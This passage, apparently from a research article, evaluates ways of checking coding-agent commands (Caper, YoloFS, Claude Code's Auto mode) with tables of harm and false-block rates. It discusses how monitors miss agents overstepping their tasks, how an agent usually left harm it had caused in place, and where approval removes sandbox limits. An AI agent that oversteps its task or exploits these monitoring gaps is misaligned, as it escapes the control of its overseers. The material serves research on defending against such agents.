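| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | n/a |
| Caper as a Claude Code hook | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

YoloFS shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. In 33 of the other 36, it left the harm in place. Seeing the effects helped much less when the agent that had caused them made the decision.

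Observing a command's effects mainly prevented false alarms, which matters because people tend to switch off a check that blocks too much harmless work. Without the report, the second model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the files that the command mentions, harm fell to 3.9%, but the second model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, it let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. Removing the diffs of changed files from the report raised harm to 13.7%.

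These results are strong, but YoloFS-Ext favours Caper because the researchers designed it so that the command's text does not reveal the harm. The SABER figures are probably a better guide to ordinary work. The test of Auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so it doesn't measure Auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. Each system attempted each task only once.

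The added time and expense are small. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Model use cost 1.9 cents per task instead of 1.7. The main practical drawback is the need for isolation. Restoring a snapshot can't recall a sent message or reverse a change on another computer, so commands that need the network require special arrangements. A program could also run harmlessly in the sandbox and cause harm later, and neither set of tests included an attacker who tried this.

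A person could also use such a report. The median report was 0.9 KB, roughly 12 full rows in a small terminal, so it could often fit in an approval prompt if the command scrolled separately. But nobody has yet tested whether these reports help people make better decisions.

### Fewer prompts, harder decisions

Caper needs no person, so it is unclear how much the display still matters. On one view, sandboxes and automatic checks deserve most of the effort. Claude Code's users approve the great majority of prompts, so a person reading them all day may add little protection. An automatic check works the same way on the hundredth command as on the first, and a sandbox limits the damage even when every check fails.

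Auto mode puts this view into practice. Wu, Chen and colleagues write that reads and edits inside the project go ahead, while shell commands go to a two-stage classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output. If it denies a command, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping its task, which is substantial, though a tired person might miss more.

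The view is largely right about where most of the protection will come from, but filtering out easy cases raises the share of harmful commands among those left for a person to review. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and ten of them are harmful. If a person sees them all, 1% of the prompts are harmful. If automatic checks settle 950 and pass on 50, including eight of the harmful ones, the share rises to 16%. Each prompt then deserves far more attention, and the person can give it more because there are fewer prompts.

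This reply depends on why a command is sent to a person. If the checks refer only doubtful commands, the prompts a person sees are riskier than average. But some prompts appear for other reasons. Since 6 November, Auto mode has asked the person or denied the call when telemetry is off and Anthropic's server can't check it. Previously, it fell back on a built-in classifier. Such calls may be no more dangerous than average, but when Auto mode asks about one, the person is the only one checking it.

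The need for a faithful display is clearest when approval removes another protection. Claude Code lists recently blocked calls, each of which has already failed a check, and approving one overrules that check. When Codex asks to run a command outside its sandbox, approval removes the sandbox's limits, so they can't protect against anything the prompt failed to show.
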